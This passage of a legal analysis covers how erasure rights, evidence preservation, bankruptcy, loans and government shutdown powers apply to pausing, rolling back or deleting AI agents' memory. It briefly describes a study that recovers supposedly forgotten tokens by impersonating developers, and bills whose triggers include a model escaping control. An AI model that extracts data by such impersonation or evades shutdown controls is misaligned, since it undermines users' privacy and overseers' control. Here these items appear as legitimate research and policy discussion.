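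### Data protection as a reason to delete

Article 17, by contrast, lets a person require erasure without undue delay if, for example, the data are no longer needed, she has withdrawn the consent on which their use depended, or someone has used them unlawfully. The organisation normally has a month to respond. Exceptions cover, for example, data needed in legal claims, and a court order to keep data may also conflict with a request. If no exception applies, the wholesaler cannot refuse the sales manager's request merely because the entry is useful.

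Complying is hard when a fact remains in summaries or when the system keeps old entries for audit. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of Kumiho, a memory system that keeps every version of an entry and only excludes outdated versions from normal searches.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how much information survives deletion from an agent's memory. They took long chat histories from a public benchmark and planted random codes in them, each described as the user's private session token. The system stored the histories as full text, key facts or one-sentence summaries. After telling the system to forget a code, they tried to recover it by asking for it directly, by asking the agent what it remembered about the user, and by posing as developers who wanted a copy of its memory.

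Their Forgetting Residue Score (FRS) is the share of codes that the agent still repeated exactly. They calculated it separately for original records and for summaries, and reported the higher figure:

FRS (worst) = max(FRS for originals, FRS for summaries).

When the system deleted only the original text, about 20% of the codes remained recoverable from summaries. With the histories stored as key facts, the figure was 21% for Google's Gemma 3 12B model and 22% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Deleting the originals had no measurable effect on the summaries. Summarising had already dropped most of the codes, and Gemma's figure was also 21% when the system deleted nothing. Rewriting the summaries from cleaned text, removing the affected text from them or blacking out the code each reduced the figure to zero.

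This is encouraging for engineers who know where the copies are, but the deletion test used only 50 chat histories and looked for exact codes. As Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, real deletion requests concern facts that an agent can reword. *MemCut* (2026) tested this harder case with 456 facts. Deleting the statement that disclosed a fact, along with everything derived from it, made the assistant answer fewer questions correctly. However, the fact could still be inferred from the rest of the memory in 85–99% of cases, compared with 94–100% before deletion. A wider search for related entries lowered this only to 48–86%.

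This is because only 1.8% of the evidence for a fact was in the same session as the disclosure. If someone mentions once that she has diabetes and later has the remark deleted, a year of clinic appointments and sugar-free orders may stay in memory. Article 17 probably does not require a provider to erase every grocery order from which somebody could guess an illness. But if the agent has written the guess down, that note is personal data too.

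If the provider cannot find everything derived from the sales manager's entry, deleting the whole memory may be its safest way to comply. Rolling back to an old copy can restore data that someone has since had erased. If the wholesaler had honoured an erasure request in month 12, restoring the copy from month 8 would bring the entry back, and somebody would have to erase it again. The right to erasure therefore makes it harder to keep the old copies that a rollback needs.

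### Effects on the five acts

None of these rules clearly prevents a provider from revoking an agent's credentials or pausing it in an emergency, although a long or unjustified pause may entitle the customer to money. The table's last column is an inference from the rules as they stood in late 2026.

| Rule | Who can use it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Content Directive, Article 14 | Consumers | Demands repair of a defect, possibly by rollback |
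| Digital Content Directive, Article 19 | Consumers | Delays optional changes that do harm, and prices them through refunds |
| Digital Content Directive, Article 16 | Consumers who end the contract over a defect or a harmful change | Delays deletion of their own content until they retrieve it |
| Data Act switching rules | Cloud customers who leave | Delay deletion, then demand it |
| Unfair-terms control | Consumers and some businesses | Can forbid deletion at will, but not for serious reasons |
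| US subscription claims | Subscribers | Would price an undisclosed downgrade |
| GDPR, Article 20 | Individuals | Demands a copy, but forbids none of the five acts |
| GDPR, Article 28 | Businesses whose provider handles personal data for them | May forbid a rollback or deletion they have not authorised |
| GDPR, Article 17 | People described in the memory | Demands deletion of particular entries |
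| Stop Killing Games proposal | Nobody, as the Commission refused it | Would have forbidden disabling a game without a working alternative |

A provider can satisfy most of the rules that delay deletion if it first pauses the agent and gives the customer a copy of the agent's files. In the wholesaler's case, that copy would contain the false supplier record, and loading it into a new agent would bring the fault back.

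## Duties to preserve state in litigation, insolvency and lending

If the wholesaler later sued the supplier to get its money back, the false supplier record in the purchasing agent would be evidence. A careful engineer would remove that record before anything else, but destroying it could be unlawful even though nobody owned it. Insolvency law and loan agreements can also require a company to keep an agent's state for the benefit of creditors and lenders.

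### When the duty to keep evidence begins

In American federal courts, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be months before anyone files one. Under *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a company must then suspend routine deletion and impose a "litigation hold", an internal instruction to keep whatever may be relevant. In England, as soon as litigation is contemplated, lawyers must tell their clients to keep documents, including electronic ones due for routine deletion.

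The duty covers material that a party controls. If the wholesaler sued only the supplier, the provider would not be a party to the case and would usually have no duty to preserve the files until a court demanded them. The wholesaler's duty might still extend to the files on the provider's servers if its contract let it ask for a copy. The wholesaler would be wise to request one and to ask the provider to postpone any rollback.

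Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the sanctions for losing electronic evidence. It applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep the evidence and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may do what is necessary to cure the harm. A judge can dismiss the case, or tell the jury to presume that the lost material was unfavourable, only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. A company would therefore be unlikely to lose its whole case because an engineer wiped a dangerous memory in good faith. Rule 37(b), which covers disobedience of a court order, does not require that intent.

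AI companies have both faced and made such claims. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) accused its rival xAI of destroying relevant communications by using disappearing messages. It argued that xAI had a duty to keep the communications, was at fault for losing them, and had harmed OpenAI's case.

### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement on 27 December 2023, and other news publishers followed. They alleged that ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and users' conversations could show how often this happened. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep everything. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

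By May, OpenAI still had not given her a commitment to do so. Her *Order* (Wang, 2025) of 13 May required the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she declined three days later in a second *Order* (Wang, 2025). She was concerned about a hypothetical user who got around the Times's paywall through ChatGPT, heard about the lawsuit and then deleted the chats. If many people did this, the deleted chats would contain more copied articles than the surviving ones, so a sample of the surviving chats would mislead the court.

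In its objection of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) replied that the publishers had no evidence that such users existed. It said it had already kept tens of billions of conversations and that complying would take months of engineering work. It also argued that the order overrode the privacy choices of people who had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, finances and relationships. It added that the order affected businesses that built products on its models, since some relied on its deletion policy in dealing with their own customers.

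District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's challenge to the order to preserve user data on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Judge Wang said in May that the order was "not forever". The duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under an agreement recorded in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland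 and the UK. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to a list of web domains, and its ordinary duty under Rule 37(e) continued.

In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and in December she refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports a March 2026 order for another 88 million logs. Preserving an agent's memory can therefore lead to strangers reading it, though a court can limit who sees it and order names removed.

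In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked for sanctions against OpenAI. They allege that it destroyed billions of logs after the Times sued, and that deletions continued after the May order. They also allege that OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the 20 million sampled chats because it had deleted the originals. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that the logs would have shown substantial copying. OpenAI contested the motion in August and called it a way around having to prove the case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The court does not seem to have ruled on the motion.

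The May order restricted only one of the five acts, deletion, but the restriction affected hundreds of millions of people who had no part in the lawsuit. The order did not require OpenAI to keep ChatGPT running or to leave its models unchanged.

### When the memory is both the hazard and the evidence

To show how the wholesaler lost its money, a lawyer would need the false record and evidence of where it came from, which summaries and skill files drew on it, and which orders relied on them. Lawyers at the firm Pillsbury point out in Internet and Technology Law's *Stateful AI* that a company may keep raw logs and derived memory for different periods. If it kept only the logs, it could lose the summary the agent acted on.

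Leaving the agent running can also destroy evidence, because it may rewrite its notes as it works. The duty to preserve evidence is therefore a reason to pause the agent quickly. An engineer could make a complete copy of its state, record the copy's digital fingerprint and store the copy where no agent can load it. The provider could then roll back or repair the working version without losing the evidence.

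An expert might want to run the agent again on its old model to test whether the false record caused the payments, but this would be impossible if the provider had retrained the model and discarded the old weights. Because a model can respond differently each time it runs, the test would provide only limited evidence, and a judge would weigh its value against the cost. Storing a copy of the weights is much cheaper than keeping the old model in service.

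### An agent in a bankrupt company

When an American company files for bankruptcy, its property and contract rights pass into an estate for the benefit of its creditors. An automatic stay begins at once, without a judge's order, and bars creditors from suing the company, seizing its assets or doing anything else "to exercise control over property of the estate". In *City of Chicago v. Fulton* (2021), the Supreme Court read those words as forbidding acts that disturb the position of estate property at the time of filing, so the city had not breached them merely by keeping cars it had impounded earlier. English law has a similar moratorium for companies in administration.

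Suppose the wholesaler were an American company that went bankrupt owing its provider money. If the provider then deleted the agent's memory over the unpaid bill, it would probably breach the stay, because the wholesaler's contract rights belong to the estate even if the files do not. Pausing the agent over the same bill after the filing might also breach the stay, because it would change the status quo. A pause that began before the filing looks more like keeping the impounded cars in *Fulton*. These are inferences, as no court seems to have applied *Fulton* to an AI agent.

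A provider that paused the agent because it was sending fraudulent orders would have a better argument, especially if the contract allowed suspension for that reason. The safest course would be to ask the judge to lift the stay, which judges can do quickly in an emergency. The stay largely exempts government bodies that enforce public-safety laws.

If the provider itself went bankrupt, the duty to protect the estate's value might prevent it from deleting its own files, although the stay would not. A trustee gathers a bankrupt company's assets and turns them into money for creditors. Under Chapter 11, the procedure for reorganising a business or selling it in an orderly way, the existing managers usually stay in charge and take on most of the trustee's duties. Wiping a valuable agent would breach those duties unless there were a good reason, such as a serious risk of harm.

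A trustee may also prefer to keep an agent running. Suppose a bankrupt provider's agents bring in $400,000 a month and cost $250,000 a month to run. Keeping them running for three months until a sale would earn creditors $450,000 and retain the customers a buyer would pay for. Pausing them for two weeks to investigate a suspected fault could drive those customers away, while much of the harm from the fault might fall on third parties.

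Two Supreme Court decisions limit this temptation. In *Reading Co. v. Brown* (1968), the court held that people harmed by negligence in running a bankrupt business are paid before its ordinary creditors. An agent that causes provable damage would therefore reduce what those creditors receive. In *Midlantic National Bank* (1986), where a trustee wanted to abandon sites holding contaminated oil, the court held that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of state laws that protect the public from identified hazards. A trustee might similarly be unable to abandon a dangerous agent while it was still running, at least where a state had such a law.

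### The Character.AI sale

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows what can happen to accumulated state when its provider fails. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that people use the service to talk with fictional characters, often for weeks or months, and that the company stores every exchange. These long-term records make the service more valuable to its users, though they are not the working files of a purchasing agent.

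Character.ai announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won its platform, brand and AI models in a bankruptcy auction (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate licence to some of the company's intellectual property, and certain legal claims, for $20 million.

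Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October. It asked to sell its assets free of existing claims "to the fullest extent authorized" by bankruptcy law (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Two days later, a coalition of states raised safety and privacy concerns with the court (Nguyen, *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*, 2026). The company's draft sale contract nevertheless left out all nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia, according to Rijo (*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

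Smirks and Pangs first offered $10 million. Its contract of 16 November required a court order letting users' chats move without anyone's further consent (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026). Character.AI's promises to the buyer about privacy and age checks would lapse when the sale closed. The court order also could not impose on the buyer any duties it had not accepted.

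The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's asset sale. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The attorneys general argued that state law barred the sale of users' personal information, particularly sensitive chats and chats that users had created as minors. They asked the court to exclude at least children's conversations and other sensitive data, as Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The buyer would also not have had to honour users' deletion requests, according to Duncan (2026) in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*.

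Bankruptcy law already places some limits on such sales. In 2000 the failed toy retailer Toysmart tried to sell customer data it had promised never to share, and Congress responded in 2005. If a sale of personal data would break the company's privacy policy, the court must now appoint an independent ombudsman and consider whether the sale would violate other laws. But disputes may still start late. Chen and colleagues point out that in the bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, states negotiated deletion rights only after customers' data had entered the estate.

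Character.AI denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. Under the winning bid, adult users' information moves with the platform so that they can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The accounts and data of users under 18 will not go to Smirks and Pangs. As of 5 December 2026, the court had not approved the sale but had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.

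The announcement leaves open what will happen to the minors' data. Families have sued the company, alleging that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm. The chats in those cases are evidence, so the company may have to keep some of the records it has agreed not to sell.

### Loans secured on an agent

A security interest lets a lender take and sell particular assets if the borrower fails to repay. In the United States, Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code covers security over software, contract rights and money that customers owe. A lender can usually take security over a customer's contract with a provider even if the contract forbids transfers, but it cannot then make the provider recognise its claim or run the agent for it. In England, where memory files are probably not property, security would more likely cover the wholesaler's contract rights, copyrights and computers.

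The loan agreement can still require the borrower to keep the files. Lenders commonly require borrowers to maintain the collateral and not to sell or impair it outside the ordinary course of business. If the wholesaler had promised its bank not to impair the agent's memory, wiping that memory could allow the bank to demand early repayment. Removing only the false record would be safer, since it would probably make the memory more valuable. A rollback that lost six months of good records would be harder to defend.

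The wholesaler's promise would not bind the provider. A cautious bank might therefore ask the provider to sign a separate agreement, for example to give ten days' notice before deleting anything. Unless that agreement had an exception for emergencies, a provider facing one would have to wait or pay damages.

Outsiders would find it hard to identify loans that rest mainly on an agent's memory or skills, because credit agreements are often private, and security over all of a company's assets can include its models and files without naming them. Loans against hardware are more visible. In 2023 the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against Nvidia chips. A lender with that kind of security has little reason to care whether a particular agent survives, as long as somebody pays to use the chips.

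Loans secured on airline loyalty schemes are a closer parallel. In 2020 United Airlines raised $6.8 billion secured on MileagePlus, its frequent-flyer programme, with collateral including the brand and members' data. The terms restricted United's freedom to cut back the programme or start a rival one. A lender that relied on an agent's earnings might want similar terms, which would discourage the borrower from deleting the agent or pausing it for long.

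### How the duties apply to the five acts

The table lists the probable effect of each duty, inferred from the rules above. The wording of a particular court order or loan agreement could change the result.

| Act | Evidence | US insolvency | Secured loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Permits it | Lets the trustee do it, but may require an unpaid provider to ask the court | Usually permits it, unless earnings fall too far |
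| Pause | Permits it, and may favour it | Same as revocation, though a trustee may not want to lose income | Usually permits a short one |
| Rollback | Permits it after a full copy | Requires a good reason from a trustee, and probably the court's permission for an outsider | May forbid it if it lowers the collateral's value |
| Deletion | Forbids it for relevant material | Usually forbids it if the state has value | Usually forbids it without the lender's consent |
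| Retraining | Permits it, but may require a copy of the old version | Leaves it to the trustee's business judgment | Permits it if the collateral keeps its value |

All three duties could apply to a single agent at once. The bankrupt provider in the earlier example might also have borrowed against its agents' earnings, and a victim of the fault might have sued it. The victim would need only a complete copy of the memory, and the provider could make that copy and stop the agents the same day. But the copy would earn nothing for the lender or the other creditors, who would still want the agents back at work before the sale.

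## When a government orders the shutdown

A government order could override everyone in that dispute, including the lender. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from Anthropic, to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored access.

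During the suspension, a business whose agent ran on one of those models could not use the agent's notes with that model, but the notes would normally have survived. An order to delete them would have harmed the business much more. Whether a government must pay for either loss depends on constitutional law in the United States and mainly on human-rights law in Europe.

### When American law requires payment

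The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". In Calabresi and Melamed's terms this is a liability rule, because the government can take the property first and pay later. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who can sue for compensation afterwards generally cannot get an injunction against an authorised taking. A successful claim would therefore make a shutdown more expensive but would rarely delay it.

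*Monsanto* is also the best authority for treating the contents of an agent's memory as property protected by the Constitution. The company had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its research on pesticides before it could sell them. The agency wanted to use that research to assess competitors' products and to disclose some of it to the public. The court held that the research contained trade secrets, which were property under Missouri law, and that the Fifth Amendment protected them. An American wholesaler's notes on its suppliers' prices might be protected for the same reason, although similar notes are probably not property in England.

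Monsanto won only in part. It had a claim for research it submitted from 1972 to 1978, because a statute then guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential and the company could reasonably rely on that guarantee. It had no claim for research submitted after Congress changed the rules in 1978, because it knew the new terms when it applied. A law that lets officials stop agents would similarly weaken the claims of anyone who built an agent after the law passed.

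American courts treat physical and regulatory takings differently. In a physical taking, the government seizes or occupies property, and it must nearly always pay. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a price-support program that required raisin growers to hand over 47% of their crop in one season. The Supreme Court held that the government's duty to pay for physical takings covers personal property as well as land.

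A regulatory taking occurs when a rule restricts what owners can do with their property so severely that fairness requires the government to compensate them. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts usually consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Owners of personal property have weaker claims here than owners of land. The judges in *Horne* repeated an earlier remark that owners of personal property should know a new regulation might make their goods worthless. The wholesaler would have a much better claim if officials took its files for the government's own use than if they banned it from using them.

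### Brewing, cedar trees and other dangerous property

Governments have long been able to stop harmful uses of property without compensating the owner. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a man had built a brewery a few years before Kansas banned the manufacture of alcohol. The building was worth about $10,000 as a brewery and no more than $2,500 for anything else. The Supreme Court held that a ban on uses the legislature considers harmful to public health, morals or safety is not a taking.

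*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) went further and let a state order the destruction of property. Virginia's state entomologist ordered landowners to cut down their ornamental red cedars, which carried a fungus that damaged nearby apple orchards. The owners received $100 towards the cost of felling and could keep the timber, but got nothing for the value of the standing trees. The court held that Virginia could destroy the cedars to save the more valuable orchards. The purchasing agent resembles those cedars if it still serves the wholesaler well but its false record harms other people.

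The law is less clear on what the government owes an innocent owner whose property it destroys in an emergency. Police in McKinney, Texas, wrecked Vicki Baker's house while trying to catch a fugitive hiding there. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the Fifth Amendment did not require payment for damage necessary to prevent imminent harm. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, but two justices wrote that the question was important and still open.

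A short pause would almost never require payment under these rules. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A court would apply the *Penn Central* factors to a pause, and two weeks without a purchasing agent would probably be too small a loss to count as a taking.

No court seems to have considered an order to delete an agent's memory. A judge might treat deletion as regulation because the government, unlike in the raisin case, would gain nothing for itself. But deletion would leave the owner with nothing, and a pause may already have removed the danger. The cedars in *Miller* could spread fungus for as long as they stood, but a paused agent can't place new orders. Officials who destroyed its memory without paying would therefore find it harder to rely on *Miller*, unless they could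 show that a stored copy was itself dangerous, for example because someone might steal and run it.

The wholesaler would also have to show that the government took property the wholesaler owned. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had contracted to buy steel plate below the market price, but the government requisitioned the manufacturer's whole output during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but only frustrated the contract, so it owed the company nothing. An order against the provider's model would frustrate the wholesaler's subscription in much the same way. The wholesaler would have a better claim if the order also destroyed its trade secrets. Even then, compensation usually equals market value, and another firm might pay little for notes that took the wholesaler 14 months to accumulate.

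Officials may also get what they want by asking. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model. A company that agrees to such a request would struggle to prove a taking, because nobody legally compelled it to act.

### The European right to possessions

Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects "possessions", which include goodwill, some business licences and the domain names in *Paeffgen*. The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes between depriving someone of a possession and controlling its use. A state that deprives someone of a possession must normally pay them an amount reasonably related to its value. A control on use must strike a fair balance between the owner's interests and the public's, and compensation is only one factor in that balance.

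In two cases about licences, the court treated the loss of the licence as control of use but struck the balance differently. In *Tre Traktörer v Sweden* (1989), the authorities withdrew a restaurant's licence to serve alcohol after finding irregularities in its accounts, and the restaurant closed. The court found no breach, even though the owner received no compensation. In *Vékony v Hungary* (2015), a family shop lost its licence to sell tobacco because the government had made tobacco sales a monopoly. The court found a breach. The family had done nothing wrong, had little time to adapt and received no compensation.

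A temporary stop on an agent would be control of use, and a government with good evidence of danger would probably not have to pay compensation. A deletion order could also be control of use, although its permanence makes it look more like deprivation. In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), police had seized copies of a schoolbook and a UK court had ordered their destruction for obscenity. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that destruction permanently deprived the publisher of the books, but it still applied the rule on controlling use because the UK court had lawfully found them illicit and dangerous.

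EU law takes a similar approach. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), the authorities had ordered two Scottish farms to destroy fish after outbreaks of disease, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the right to property did not require compensation. A government that deleted an agent's memory after a fair finding that the agent was dangerous could rely on both cases. Deleting a safe agent's memory to promote a domestic competitor would be much harder to justify without compensation.

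### Corrective orders under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets authorities stop AI systems without owning or seizing them. If a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and breaks the Act's rules, a national authority can use Article 79 to give the operator up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal stops the system from reaching new customers, while a recall applies to customers who already have it and can include disabling it. If the operator does not comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system.

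The European Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, such as the one the purchasing agent runs on. It can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers that refuse, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

For the purchasing agent, a correction might mean removing the false supplier record and everything derived from it, and a recall might mean switching the agent off. The Act does not list deletion of an agent's memory as a separate measure, but it applies the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation to AI systems, and that regulation lets authorities require a company to destroy a product or make it inoperable. Authorities would have to show that such an order was proportionate, which would be difficult if a narrow correction were enough.

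The Act does not provide compensation for providers or customers who suffer losses from such an order. It does protect some evidence. After a serious incident involving a high-risk system, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Rolling back an agent before telling them could breach this rule, but pausing it normally would not. The wholesaler's agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, but an agent that screens job applicants probably is.

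### Orders to delete models

In several cases, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has made companies destroy models built on data it alleged they had obtained unlawfully. This goes further than ordering a company to stop using a system.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that it misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, and used customers' photos to develop face-recognition technology. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos and the facial data, along with any models or algorithms it had developed from them. The FTC relied on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

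The next year the FTC achieved a similar result under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight. The government alleged that the company had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. WW and Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the unlawfully collected data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

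Because both companies settled, no court decided whether the FTC could impose this remedy on a company that refused. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that one of the agency's main powers to seek court orders did not let it recover money for past wrongs. A company might argue that an order to destroy a valuable model similarly penalizes past conduct. The FTC could answer that the company would otherwise keep profiting from data it had no right to use. A company would have a weak claim for compensation if it had agreed to the deletion in a settlement or if a court had found that it broke the law.

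An FTC order of this kind could cover an agent's memory if the agent had collected its notes unlawfully. It could also cover summaries and skill files derived from those notes, which would be as hard to trace as they are after an erasure request.

Deleting the weights would affect even more people. If a provider had trained a model partly on unlawful data, an order to destroy the model would force every customer to switch to a replacement, including customers who had done nothing wrong. If their skill files worked less well with the replacement, customers who complained would face the same difficulty as the steel buyer in *Omnia*.

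### Who could block a model under the 2026 bills

By December 2026 several members of Congress had proposed broader powers to stop advanced AI, but none of their bills was law. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Homeland Security Secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown. One trigger would be a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026).

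The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers the system to others, the operator must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day. Incidents during structured testing do not count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

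*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and, like MONITOR, would rely on independent organisations to check models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. These orders could stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

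Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill of its own, which Politico published in October. The company's head of federal affairs said it translated Anthropic's policy ideas into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Under this draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. The thresholds in the table come from Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

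| Proposal | Who could block a model | On what showing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | An emergency, such as a loss of control |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | The government, under a regime run by a new Commerce regulator | That the model is dangerous, with no binding federal standard |
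| MONITOR Act | The government, by refusing approval | The developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger before release, or serious and immediate danger in an emergency |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |

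Developers would probably have the weakest claims for compensation under the MONITOR Act. A company that knew it needed approval to release its model could hardly say it had expected to release it without approval, just as Monsanto could not complain about rules it knew when it submitted its later research. An emergency order against a model already in wide use would upset more expectations, though the danger would give the government a strong defence.

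Anthropic's draft would give customers' accumulated memory the most influence over a shutdown. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department and would have to consider the harm that a block would cause the developer, users and the public. If 5,000 businesses each had to spend $20,000 rebuilding their agents' memory for another model, the developer could point to $100 million in harm to users. That figure would be far lower if the businesses could move their files.

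Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The judge would presumably see that harm in the Commerce Department's evidence anyway, since the department must prove a catastrophic risk to win. But the draft would require the judge to weigh the harm from blocking the model and not the harm from leaving it available. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's provisions on overriding state law, and has suggested that later proposals will address some of the other criticisms.

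The sponsors' statements and the accounts by Stanciuc and by Hashim and colleagues mention no compensation for customers, no immunity for providers that obey an order and no duty to preserve what agents have stored. Summaries often omit such clauses, so the legislation may still include them. If the final law had none of them, the Fifth Amendment would still apply. A provider would probably rely on contract terms that let it suspend a service for legal reasons, and its duties to keep evidence would normally continue. An order to shut down a model would not in itself require anyone to erase customers' notes.

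All these proposals concern powerful models, and a single customer's faulty agent, such as the wholesaler's with its false supplier record, would be far too small a problem to justify a federal order under their tests. But if the government blocked the underlying model for another reason, the wholesaler's agent would stop along with every other agent that depended on it.

### How property status helps a government seize an agent

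A wholesaler that persuaded a court that its agent was property would have a stronger claim to compensation, but the government could also confiscate the agent more easily. Governments' powers to freeze assets or take the proceeds of crime usually apply only to property, which is why the US Treasury's sanctions on Tornado Cash failed in *Van Loon*.

Kentucky faced a similar problem in 2008, when it tried to seize 141 online gambling domain names under a law against illegal gambling devices. A state appeals court held that a domain name was not such a device, but Kentucky's Supreme Court later set that ruling aside because the challengers had not shown they had standing. The dispute shows that a seizure can depend on whether the wording of the law covers something intangible.

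Modern confiscation laws use broader language. The UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 covers "intangible or incorporeal property", and a US statute on forfeiting drug profits includes "rights, privileges, interests, claims, and securities". In 2022 the British tax authority seized three NFTs, unique blockchain tokens, while investigating a suspected £1.4 million tax fraud. A token that records an agent's identity would be similarly open to seizure, and a transferable agent account might be too. A memory file that anyone can copy would be a less obvious target.

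Police with a warrant can search an agent's memory and copy its notes even if nobody owns them, because the federal rule on search warrants defines property to include information. Whether the memory is legally property would matter more if police wanted to take the agent away permanently.

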